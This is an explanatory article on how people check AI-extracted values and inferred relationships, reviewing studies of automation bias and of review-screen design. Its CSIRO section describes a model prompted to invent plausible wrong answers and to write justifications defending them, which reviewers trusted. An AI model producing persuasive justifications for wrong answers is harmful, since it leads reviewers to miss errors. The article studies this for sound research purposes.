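# Checking, correcting and overriding what AI extracts and infers: design choices and the evidence on whether people catch errors

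## Extracted values, inferred relationships and why people miss errors in them

Information extraction software turns ordinary text into structured data, such as a figure in a spreadsheet, a date in a form, or a link between two names in a database. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this with documents of almost any layout, and they can also infer things that no document states. They make mistakes at both tasks, so a person usually reviews the output before anyone relies on it. How many mistakes the reviewer catches depends partly on the tools the screen provides for checking, and partly on habits people form when they work with machines that are mostly right.

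Take an invented company notice:

> Marlow Freight Ltd had revenue of £41.2 million in the year to March 2025. Dr A. Reyes joined its board in May. The company buys most of its diesel from Tern Fuels, which Ana Reyes founded in 2011 and still owns.

Extraction means copying or condensing a fact that the source states, as when a program asked for a company's revenue returns "£41.2 million". The program could get this wrong, for instance by dropping the word "million", but a reader who finds the relevant sentence in the source can check the figure in seconds.

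Suppose the program also reports that Marlow Freight buys its diesel from a company owned by one of its own directors, which an auditor would want to know. No sentence in the notice states this. The program inferred it by combining the second and third sentences and adding two steps. It treated "Dr A. Reyes" and "Ana Reyes" as the same person, a step known as entity mapping (working out which known person, thing or concept a name refers to). It also applied the rule that whoever joins a board is a director. The result is a relationship inference, and it can be false even when every sentence it is based on is true. For example, Dr A. Reyes might be Ana's cousin Andrés. A reviewer couldn't discover this from the highlighted passages, because the evidence that would expose the mistake is in a register of directors.

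Many systems store such conclusions in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts called triples, each in the form entity, relationship, entity. An inferred triple such as "Dr A. Reyes, owns, Tern Fuels" looks the same as one the program copied from a page. A reader can tell a copied fact from a guess only by its provenance, the record of which source and passage it came from. The system can also base further inferences on an error in the graph before anyone notices it.

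### Verifying, correcting and overriding

"Human review" can mean any of three powers, and a system may grant one of them without the rest.

Verifying an output means finding out whether it is right, which requires evidence. For the revenue figure, a link to the first sentence is enough. For the diesel supplier, the reviewer needs to see both passages, the claim that the two Reyeses are the same person, and the rule, presented so that each can be questioned separately.

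Correcting an output means replacing it with the right one, so the user must be able to edit the field where the error started. If a clerk can delete the link between Marlow Freight and its director's company but cannot separate Andrés from Ana, the link will probably reappear after the next run.

An override is a decision to stop an output from taking effect. The reviewer needs the authority to make that decision, and it has to change what happens next, for example by releasing a payment or stopping an investigation. A "reject" button that nobody downstream acts on only records the reviewer's comment.

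A clerk who can edit a field but can't see the source has to guess, while one who can see the source but lacks authority can't stop an output they know is wrong from taking effect. Medicine offers a real example of checking, correcting and overriding being confused. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the ordinary transaction as one in which a system produces an output and the clinician accepts, rejects or modifies it. Rejecting is an override and modifying is a correction, but the list omits verification, and a clinician can accept an output without checking it. The article treats support for independent verification as a design choice. It cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who found that over-acceptance was most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages acceptance by default.

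### Automation bias and its opposite

A reviewer who can check, correct and override an AI's output may do none of these. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

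The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as confirming revenue of £41.2 thousand because the program filled it in. An omission error is failing to act because the program gave no alert. Many review screens highlight doubtful values, and a reviewer who reads only those will miss every wrong value the program didn't highlight.

People can also trust an algorithm too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, and people who have seen an algorithm fail often forgive it less readily than they would a colleague. The findings on aversion are mixed, and in some experiments people prefer the algorithm's advice, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. On a review screen, automation bias leads reviewers to miss errors and aversion leads them to change correct values, so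 a warning that reduces automation bias may increase aversion.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the classic measurement of automation bias, compared people flying a simulator with a computer monitoring aid to people who had only their instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. The flights included 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It missed six events and, on six others, gave an instruction that the gauges or the map plainly contradicted.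 The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%). One student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Unclear instructions probably don't explain these errors, because the right answer was on the same screen and the students knew which source to believe.

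Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial with working pilots rather than students. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka also tested remedies on another 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every directive made a detectable difference. Training reduced the number of wrong directives students followed, but not the number of events they missed.

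Researchers have since run a similar test with written medical advice from a language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

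Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The scores appear to average over all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably closer to twice that. The model is now old, but this matters less because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. The comparison group is a bigger limitation because it received correct advice rather than no advice. The gap therefore combines the harm of bad recommendations with the loss of good ones, and the trial didn't measure how these physicians would have done unaided.

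Information shown beside the advice can make some difference. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of similar design, in which all 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating that the researchers computed from three other models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anything from trivial to large.

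### Why the errors get through

Much of the reason people miss errors is that relying on the aid saves effort. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and she compared the aid to a team-mate who lets them slack off. Her data fit this explanation, as students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66.

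A prescribing experiment in Australia used software logs to measure how much alerts reduced checking. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), 120 medical students prescribed drugs for fictional patients, using a system with a built-in drug reference. One drug in each scenario was dangerous for the patient. Without alerts, the students spent 34% of their time in the reference. With correct alerts they spent 18.2%, which is arguably sensible, since the software had already found the problem. With incorrect alerts, which missed the dangerous drug and flagged a harmless one, they spent 26.6%, still less than with no alerts. Students who did not open the relevant page of the reference were more likely to make a prescribing error.

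Even among students who consulted the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% followed the alert. The article compares this to "looking but not seeing" in studies of pilots. A log of whether the reviewer opened the source is about the easiest evidence of diligence for a review screen to collect, but it doesn't show that the reviewer noticed an error.

Feeling that work has become easier is poor evidence that it is going well. In an earlier analysis of the same prescribing data, students who missed dangerous drugs reported lower mental load than those who caught them, which suggests that people miss errors because they make too little effort rather than because they are overloaded. Similarly, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians who worked through hard eye cases with a conversational AI felt more confident and less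 burdened, even when the AI had turned their correct answer into an incorrect one.

A second cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first answer they see. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians did so too, particularly when the model's explanation came first. Extraction tools usually follow this order, with the program filling in the field before the reviewer looks at the document.

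People also learn trust from experience, and they stop checking a system that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller drop but still a large one. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

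General suspicion seems to be weak protection, because knowing that a machine is sometimes wrong doesn't show when it is wrong. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its bad directives. Those who estimated more bad directives did make fewer errors.

The effort of checking bears most directly on the difference between the revenue figure and the diesel supplier. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies in which people could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, although the prevailing view had been that it arises only when people juggle several. These single tasks were typically diagnoses with high verification complexity, meaning roughly that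 a person had to find and combine a lot of information to check the answer. That describes inferred relationships much better than extracted values. If Lyell and Coiera are right, reviewers should miss more errors in the relationships, even with equally good intentions.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. The prescribing experiment, whose main results appear in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found no effect of task complexity on these errors. Its harder scenarios had eight prescriptions instead of three and more patient details to compare, but in both versions the built-in viewer contained the decisive page for each drug. People may cope with more checks of the same kind but fail when the evidence for a single check is scattered, though none of these studies tested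 that directly.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the vocabulary of "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault in the operator's attitude. They argue that several different mechanisms can lead a person to miss something that an alerting system also missed, and that blaming attitude leads organisations to use training and new procedures, which address only some of the causes. Skitka's results give this argument some support, since training did not change how many events people missed.

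Reviewers can also lose the skill to catch errors over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial process control, pointed out that automation leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could automate, plus the tiring job of monitoring. Operators no longer practise the work, so they lose the skill that monitoring depends on. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before, to be ready for rare but crucial interventions. A reviewer who has not read a company's accounts unaided for two years is in a similar position when the program extracts a wrong figure from them.

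### Four measures, and what accuracy leaves out

Suppose a program extracts 1,000 values and gets 950 right. Two people review the batch. The first accepts every value without reading it. The second reads the sources, catches 40 of the 50 errors, and marks 60 correct values as wrong. Each cell below gives the first reviewer's count and then the second's.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer marks as wrong |
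|---|---|---|
| Output is right (950) | 950 / 890 | 0 / 60 |
| Output is wrong (50) | 50 / 10 | 0 / 40 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Accepts everything | Reads the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | wrong outputs marked ÷ all wrong outputs | 0% | 80% |
| False-correction rate | right outputs marked ÷ all right outputs | 0% | 6.3% |
| Acceptance rate | outputs accepted ÷ all outputs | 100% | 90% |
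| Accuracy | (right outputs accepted + wrong outputs marked) ÷ all outputs | 95% | 93% |

The reviewer who did nothing scores higher on accuracy, but that 95% is entirely the program's work. Accuracy also treats a missed error and a false correction as equally bad, and whether that is fair depends on what happens to the values a reviewer marks. If the second reviewer typed a wrong number over each of the 60 good values, the batch did get worse. If a mark only sends the value to a colleague for another look, the 60 false alarms take some time, but the 40 catches may well be worth it.

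The flight simulator study found the same apparent contradiction with real people. According to the 1999 abstract, students without an aid outperformed those with one, yet Skitka reports that over all 100 events, aided students gave 88.67 correct responses and unaided students 83.68. The difference depends on whether the aid worked. On the 88 events where it prompted correctly, aided students got 83.03 right and unaided students 71.85. By subtraction, on the 12 events where it failed, aided students got 5.64 right and unaided students 11.83. The aid improved performance overall, but the students using it handled fewer than half of its failures. In *Automation bias*, a review with a focus on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) similarly report that decision support mostly improves performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors that come with it.

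Organisations tend to have the acceptance rate because software can log it without anyone knowing which outputs were right. On its own, the rate is nearly useless for judging how well people review. With the program above, a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of values, but so would an inattentive one who rejected 50 at random. To measure detection, someone has to plant errors or have experts redo a sample from scratch to find them. Experimenters usually plant many errors. In the simulator, the aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the physicians in Pakistan received wrong advice in three of six cases. A good extraction program makes far fewer mistakes, so if people learn trust from a run of correct answers, reviewers in an ordinary office may catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in these experiments did.

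## Checking emissions figures that an AI took from company reports

Emissions figures in company reports are among the easiest extracted values to check, because each is in a table that fits on one screen and an expert can settle which number is right. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used such figures to test how people review values they believe an AI has extracted. They recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website for short paid tasks, and paid each £1.95 to check ten values.

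Each screen showed one table from a company report and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as business travel. The participant chose "Correct" or "Incorrect". The bottom of the screen listed the rules for a valid value, which had to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount rather than a percentage, be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent, and belong to the right scope. Everyone had already read the rules in a short tutorial and seen two examples.

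The researchers wrote the "AI" values themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that a language model had made on similar tables in an earlier project. They varied three conditions at random. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they chose "Incorrect", while the rest only had to click. The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven values counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

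### The cost of typing a number

Although typing one number is a small task, participants who had to do it marked fewer values as wrong. They missed more errors but also made fewer false corrections. Beck and colleagues had predicted the drop in corrections from survey research, in which respondents start to avoid an answer once they learn that it brings follow-up questions. Accepting and rejecting also take unequal effort in some government software, including at the UK Home Office.

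The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the preprint's simple comparison, participants who had to type got 68% of the seven values right and the others got 66%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). The preprint found no difference in a regression that adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title in Harvard Data Science Review, and its abstract reports the fewer corrections and the extra missed errors but no gain in accuracy from typing. Two percentage points on seven values is about one more right answer for every seven participants, which is too little to justify recommending a typing step.

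Accuracy could hold steady while people missed more errors because they also made fewer false corrections. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the paper, gives regression coefficients that convert to approximate percentages. The typing step cut the detection rate from about 70% to 65% and the false-correction rate from about 39% to 31%, averaged over the bonus and early-suggestion conditions. These figures describe the regression's reference group (Asian American women under 35 who worked fast and were sceptical of AI), so other participants' rates will differ. But they imply accuracy of 66% without typing and 67% with it, close to what the preprint reports for all participants.

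On average, participants caught about 2.8 of the four wrong values without the typing step and 2.6 with it. They wrongly marked about 1.2 of the three right values as errors without the step and 0.9 with it. With the step, they gave about 0.2 fewer correct answers on the wrong values and about 0.2 more on the right ones, so accuracy barely changed.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in false corrections than for the rise in missed errors. The rise was significant in the preprint's simple comparison, but in the dissertation the coefficient for people with no bonus who saw three correct early suggestions was small enough to be due to chance.

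Participants dropped roughly 7% of the justified marks and 19% of the unjustified ones, which also casts some doubt on laziness as the whole explanation. If they had accepted values at random to avoid typing, the two rates would have been about the same. Some may have looked for the right number and found that the AI's value was correct, which would make the typing step partly a useful check. Or people may save effort mainly where they are least sure. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

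### Errors that only the rules reveal

Participants caught some types of error much more often than others. They marked a number as wrong 82% of the time when the researchers had altered its digits, and about 77% of the time when the AI's value was a real number from the wrong cell, such as the figure for another year or scope. When the number was in the right place but broke one of the rules for a valid value, they caught it only 31% of the time.

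A reviewer can catch the first two errors by comparing the sentence with the table. They read "2020" and "Scope 3" in the sentence, find that row and column, and check whether the numbers match. This comparison doesn't reveal a rule error, because the numbers do match. Suppose a table gives Scope 1 emissions of 4,100 tonnes, and a footnote adds that this covers only the European plants. A program that returns 4,100 has copied the cell correctly, but that figure is not the company's Scope 1 emissions. To notice the error, the reviewer has to read the footnote, remember that a valid figure covers the whole company, and realize that this one doesn't.

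Participants made the opposite mistake with a table from BlackBerry, the Canadian technology company. Only 21% accepted the AI's value, which was correct. Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from the average electricity in the local grid (location-based) or from the electricity contracts they have signed (market-based), and participants needed to know the difference to judge the value. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers were unlikely to know this and that another report might have been a better choice.

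Participants missed about seven in ten rule errors even though the rules were on every screen, so showing definitions on a review screen may not be enough. With a general list at the bottom of the page, the reviewer has to work out which rule matters for the table. A more promising design would put the relevant rule beside the number as a question, such as "Does this figure cover the whole company?", and highlight the footnote with the answer. Nobody tested that here, and it would only work if the software could find the right footnote. For terms like "market-based", a one-line definition might be enough for an accountant but not for someone new to the idea.

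### From seven values to a thousand

The participants' accuracy of about 67% was only about ten points better than rejecting all seven values, which would have given four right answers (57%). Accepting all seven without looking would have given three (43%).

Few organisations would use a program that is wrong more than half the time. The table applies the dissertation's approximate rates, before rounding, to a batch of 1,000 values like the earlier one, where accepting every value gave a score of 95%.

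| 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong | Click only | Must type the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 35 | 32 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 18 |
| Right values marked as wrong | 366 | 296 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 69% |

The typing step hardly changed accuracy in the experiment, yet here it adds seven points. People behave the same way in both calculations, but here right values outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so reducing false corrections has a much larger effect on accuracy. The step prevents about 30 false corrections for each additional error it lets through. A firm compiling rough industry averages might like that trade-off, but an auditor looking for one misstated figure probably wouldn't.

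The number of false corrections in the table is almost certainly too high for ordinary work. BlackBerry's value appears to have been one of only three correct values that counted, and 79% of participants wrongly rejected it. The false-correction rate on the other two was probably around 10% to 15%. At that rate, the batch would have 95 to 143 false corrections rather than 300 or more.

It's also doubtful that the detection rates would carry over to an ordinary office, because participants met an error on four of the last seven screens, far more often than office reviewers would. The session was also short, and Beck and colleagues suggest that typing could become more of a burden in a longer one. But a professional who knows emissions accounting should catch more of the rule errors, and may care more about the result than someone who does many small online tasks. The median participant for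 whom Prolific had records had completed 523 tasks before this one.

### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Seeing three wrong values first, rather than three right ones, had no clear effect on how well people reviewed the next seven. This seems to conflict with the idea that reviewers learn to trust an AI after a run of correct answers, as in the mammogram experiment that opened with ten correct suggestions, but three is a short run, and even the group that first saw right values met four errors soon afterwards. Participants also seem to have had no feedback, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to lose confidence in the AI. The result is weak evidence about how people review after months with a reliable program.

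The bonus made no clear difference either. It was small, and only one in ten participants could expect to get it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying their best, in which case more money couldn't help someone who didn't understand market-based emissions. They mention messages from participants who found the task itself motivating.

A week before the task, the researchers asked some of the participants six questions about AI and automation. Those more favourable to AI missed more errors, while the more sceptical made more false corrections. According to the regression in Beck's dissertation, a reference-group participant in the more sceptical half missed about 30% of errors, compared with about 38% for a similar person in the more favourable half. The sceptics' miss rate fits the earlier evidence that general suspicion offers only limited protection.

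The dissertation's regression doesn't support the published abstract's claim that these attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. It shows larger differences between some ethnic groups, and between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else. The later paper may show a bigger contrast because it divides attitude scores into four groups instead of two, but the claim still seems too strong. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better at the task. Only 1,230 participants, fewer than half, answered the attitude questions. The rest performed much like the people who were favourable to AI, which suggests that an organisation hiring reviewers without asking about their views would mostly get people who trust AI.

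The result on speed may be more useful to a manager. After adjustment, the fastest quarter of the reference group missed about 30% of errors and the slower three quarters about 20%. Within the slower group, extra time brought almost no improvement. This is probably why the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, as a straight-line measure can miss a difference that exists only at one end. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the values they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. A log of time per screen could therefore help to identify people who rush through a whole batch, but not the particular values they misjudged.

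### How suggested labels change the reviewer's answer

Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without an AI's suggestion, so their experiment can't show how much the suggestions influenced people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included such a group in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, which studied a different task. Their 410 crowd workers read excerpts from recorded community conversations and chose which themes each one contained. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers had no AI help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

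When people worked unaided, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they could see the proposals, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of proposed labels that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the labels in advance, which is similar to an extraction tool filling in a field. The rise was smaller when the suggestions appeared in plain text.

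These themes are a matter of judgement, and unaided people often disagreed, so some of the shift towards GPT-4's labels could be improvement. But the experiment does show that agreement among reviewers is not good evidence for a label once they have all seen the same suggestion, because they may have accepted it without checking it independently.

The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators took about 54 seconds per excerpt and those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, although some of the difference may come from an extra question asking whether the suggestions helped. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident that they understood the task. They did no better or worse on simple comprehension questions, so they didn't shift towards GPT-4 just because they had stopped reading.

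This difference could change what a health department concludes from the conversations. Unaided annotators found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest motive in its group. Annotators who saw text suggestions found it in 19, where it tied for second most common.

The suggestions also made the model look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An organisation likewise overestimates its extraction program's accuracy if it judges it by how many values reviewers changed, because every error they miss is counted as a correct value.

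An AI's suggestion is usually less likely to change someone's mind about an emissions table than about a conversation, because the reader can point to the right cell in the table. The difference is smaller for rule errors, where two numbers may both look reasonable. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative labels might reduce the influence of a single suggestion, but they didn't test either.

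### Separating the flag from the fix

Beck and colleagues recommend dividing the work if typing discourages people from reporting errors. One group would check each value and mark the wrong ones, and another would supply the corrections. Marking a value would then take the first group no more effort than accepting it. A single reviewer could also mark doubtful values on a first pass and correct them later, but may still be reluctant to mark values they know they will have to correct.

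Dividing the work this way would leave the second group with many correct values to review. At the rates in the table above, they would receive about 400 of the 1,000 values, and only 35 of those would be real errors. Even with a false-correction rate of 13%, they would receive about 160. They would also need to be willing to restore a value that the first group had wrongly rejected. If they assume that every mark is justified, they will look for another number and may replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

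Beck's dissertation calls for expert review of the rule errors. But experts who see only the values that the first reviewers marked would never see most of these errors, because the first reviewers accept about 70% of them. The organisation would have to choose the experts' cases by the kind of table. For example, it could send them every Scope 2 value from a report that gives both a location-based and a market-based figure, whatever the first reviewer decided.

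Another way to remove the imbalance is to make accepting a value take as much work as rejecting it. The screen could leave the AI's value unconfirmed until the reviewer clicks the table cell that holds the right number. If the numbers match, the click confirms the value. If they don't, the clicked number replaces the AI's without any typing. This should help most with altered digits and values taken from the wrong cell. It would do little for a figure that covers only the European plants, since the reviewer would click the same wrong cell as the AI.

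## Source document, retrieved passage or AI explanation: what helps a person check an answer

The evidence for many extracted answers is somewhere in a long document. A review tool can show the whole document, pick out the passages that seem relevant, or have an AI explain why the answer is right. Passages and explanations save reading time, but the reviewer may not notice if the software that produced them left something out or got something wrong.

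Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared these three aids. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and asked each to judge 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. The answers came from three articles on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, each about research on a threatened animal. A table for each article listed the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants clicked a tick or a cross beside each answer, then rated how sure they were. They didn't have to correct the answers they rejected, so rejecting an answer took no more effort than accepting it.

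A small OpenAI language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had extracted all 15 answers correctly, so the researchers prompted it again for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. For a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the false one was Alberta, Canada.

### How the researchers made the aids

A button beside each answer opened a side panel. For 54 participants, the panel held the full article as a PDF, which they could scroll and search. Another 54 saw three paragraphs from the article, and the remaining 54 saw an AI explanation.

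The researchers chose the paragraphs with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query, weighting rare words more heavily. The query combined the name of the field with the AI's answer, for example "Location of the study" and "Alberta, Canada". This method finds the paragraphs that most resemble the AI's answer, so it may miss a paragraph that refutes it. But the reviewer still reads the article's own words, and can notice if none of the paragraphs mention Alberta.

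For the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B the full article and the answer, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was incorrect instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to treat the explanation as an independent second opinion. In fact, it came from the same model as the answer, and that model had been prompted to defend the answer. Some people make a similar mistake without being told this. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chatbot search, some participants checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

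### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Participants with explanations took 25.4 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33.0 for those with passages and 45.8 for those with the document. Accuracy was 80.8% with explanations, 83.1% with passages and 85.7% with the document, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The explanations saved time, but people who read them accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right.

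Because the researchers knew how many answers were wrong, it's possible to work out the detection rate from accuracy and acceptance. Suppose exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Acceptance counts the right answers that people accepted plus the errors they missed. Accuracy counts the same right answers plus the errors they caught. Subtracting accuracy from acceptance removes the right answers and leaves:

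acceptance − accuracy = 0.30 × (share of errors missed − share of errors caught)

The two shares add up to 1, so:

detection rate = ½ × [1 − (acceptance − accuracy) ÷ 0.30]

For people with explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057. Dividing by 0.30 gives 0.19, and half of 0.81 is about 0.40.

| | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
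| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-correction rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. They agree with the researchers' own comparison, in which people with explanations did significantly worse on the wrong answers than either of the other groups. The gap was larger against people with passages (1.78 standard deviations) than against people with the document (1.18), as in the table. The calculated difference of seven percentage points between passages and the document is less certain, since with groups of 54 it could easily be chance.

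Accuracy doesn't show most of this because people with explanations missed about 60% of the errors but rejected almost no right answers. In the earlier batch of 1,000 values with 50 errors, the same rates would give 95% accuracy with explanations, 90% with the document and 84% with passages. Reviewers with explanations would be the most accurate but catch only 20 of the 50 errors, compared with 37 for those with the document and 40 for those with passages. Reviewers with passages would also mark about 150 correct values as wrong.

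Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate rate for accepting the AI's answers and conclude that people shown retrieved passages relied on the AI slightly too little. But people given the source document accepted 71.5% and still missed about a quarter of the errors.

Even 40% may overstate how well people can find errors when given an explanation that supports the answer, because the explanation itself may have pointed out some of the errors they caught.

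### Finding the evidence and giving the verdict

Irons and colleagues explain the result with older research on automation. Software that gathers information usually improves people's performance, but if it also recommends a decision, people tend to get worse at noticing its mistakes because they disengage from the task and know less about the situation. The passages automated only the search and left participants to judge, while the explanations also supplied a judgement.

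People given explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. Their average trust in it was 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people given the document and 4.3 among those given passages. Trust in the supporting information was about the same in all three groups. People who trusted the answering AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), whereas trust in the supporting information had no clear relationship with acceptance. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers, concluded that the AI must be accurate, and may then have checked less carefully. If so, a warning that explanations can be wrong might have little effect, since people trusted the explanations only about as much as the other groups trusted the document or passages.

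Participants gave no sign of noticing that they missed the most errors with the explanations. Confidence was almost the same in every group, and people given explanations rated them as more useful than people given the full document rated it. A company that chose between these aids by surveying its users could easily pick the explanations.

The distinction between searching and judging is plausible, but this experiment alone can't establish it. The explanations also differed from the passages in other ways. They were fluent prose in the model's own words, and the reader had no source text to compare them with. An earlier experiment offers some further evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with ten passages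 from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 minutes with passages. But when ChatGPT reached the wrong verdict, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with passages and 49% for people with no help.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, without saying which side was right. This reduced overreliance, which fits the idea that giving a verdict is part of the problem, but people still did no better than with passages alone. Showing passages and an explanation together had much the same result. Each version had only 16 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

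The CSIRO experiment extends this finding to answers extracted from a document. It used larger groups and included the whole document as a comparison. It also gives stronger support for showing passages. In the earlier experiment, people had to read ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each, which took two and a half times as long as reading an explanation. In the CSIRO experiment, they had three paragraphs to read, and the difference was under eight seconds.

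*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a paper on whether AI justifications help people spot mistakes, cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people do better with an AI because they don't let people verify whether the answer is correct. By that standard, a paragraph from the source article that gives the location as Scotland is more useful than a well-written argument that it is Alberta.

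### Single facts, lists and summaries

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated the two single-fact fields, location and digital technology, from the three that needed a list or a summary. For single facts, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the aids. Lists and summaries were harder for everyone, and on these, people with the source document were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They also scored higher than people with retrieved passages, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

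On these harder answers, explanations and passages led people towards opposite mistakes. People accepted answers much more often with explanations than with the document, and less often with passages. Irons and colleagues speculate that people reject an answer when the paragraphs don't contain enough to confirm it. For instance, one correct answer listed predators and changes in spring weather as threats to the capercaillie. If the three paragraphs mentioned only predators, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the AI had invented the claim about weather or found it elsewhere in the article.

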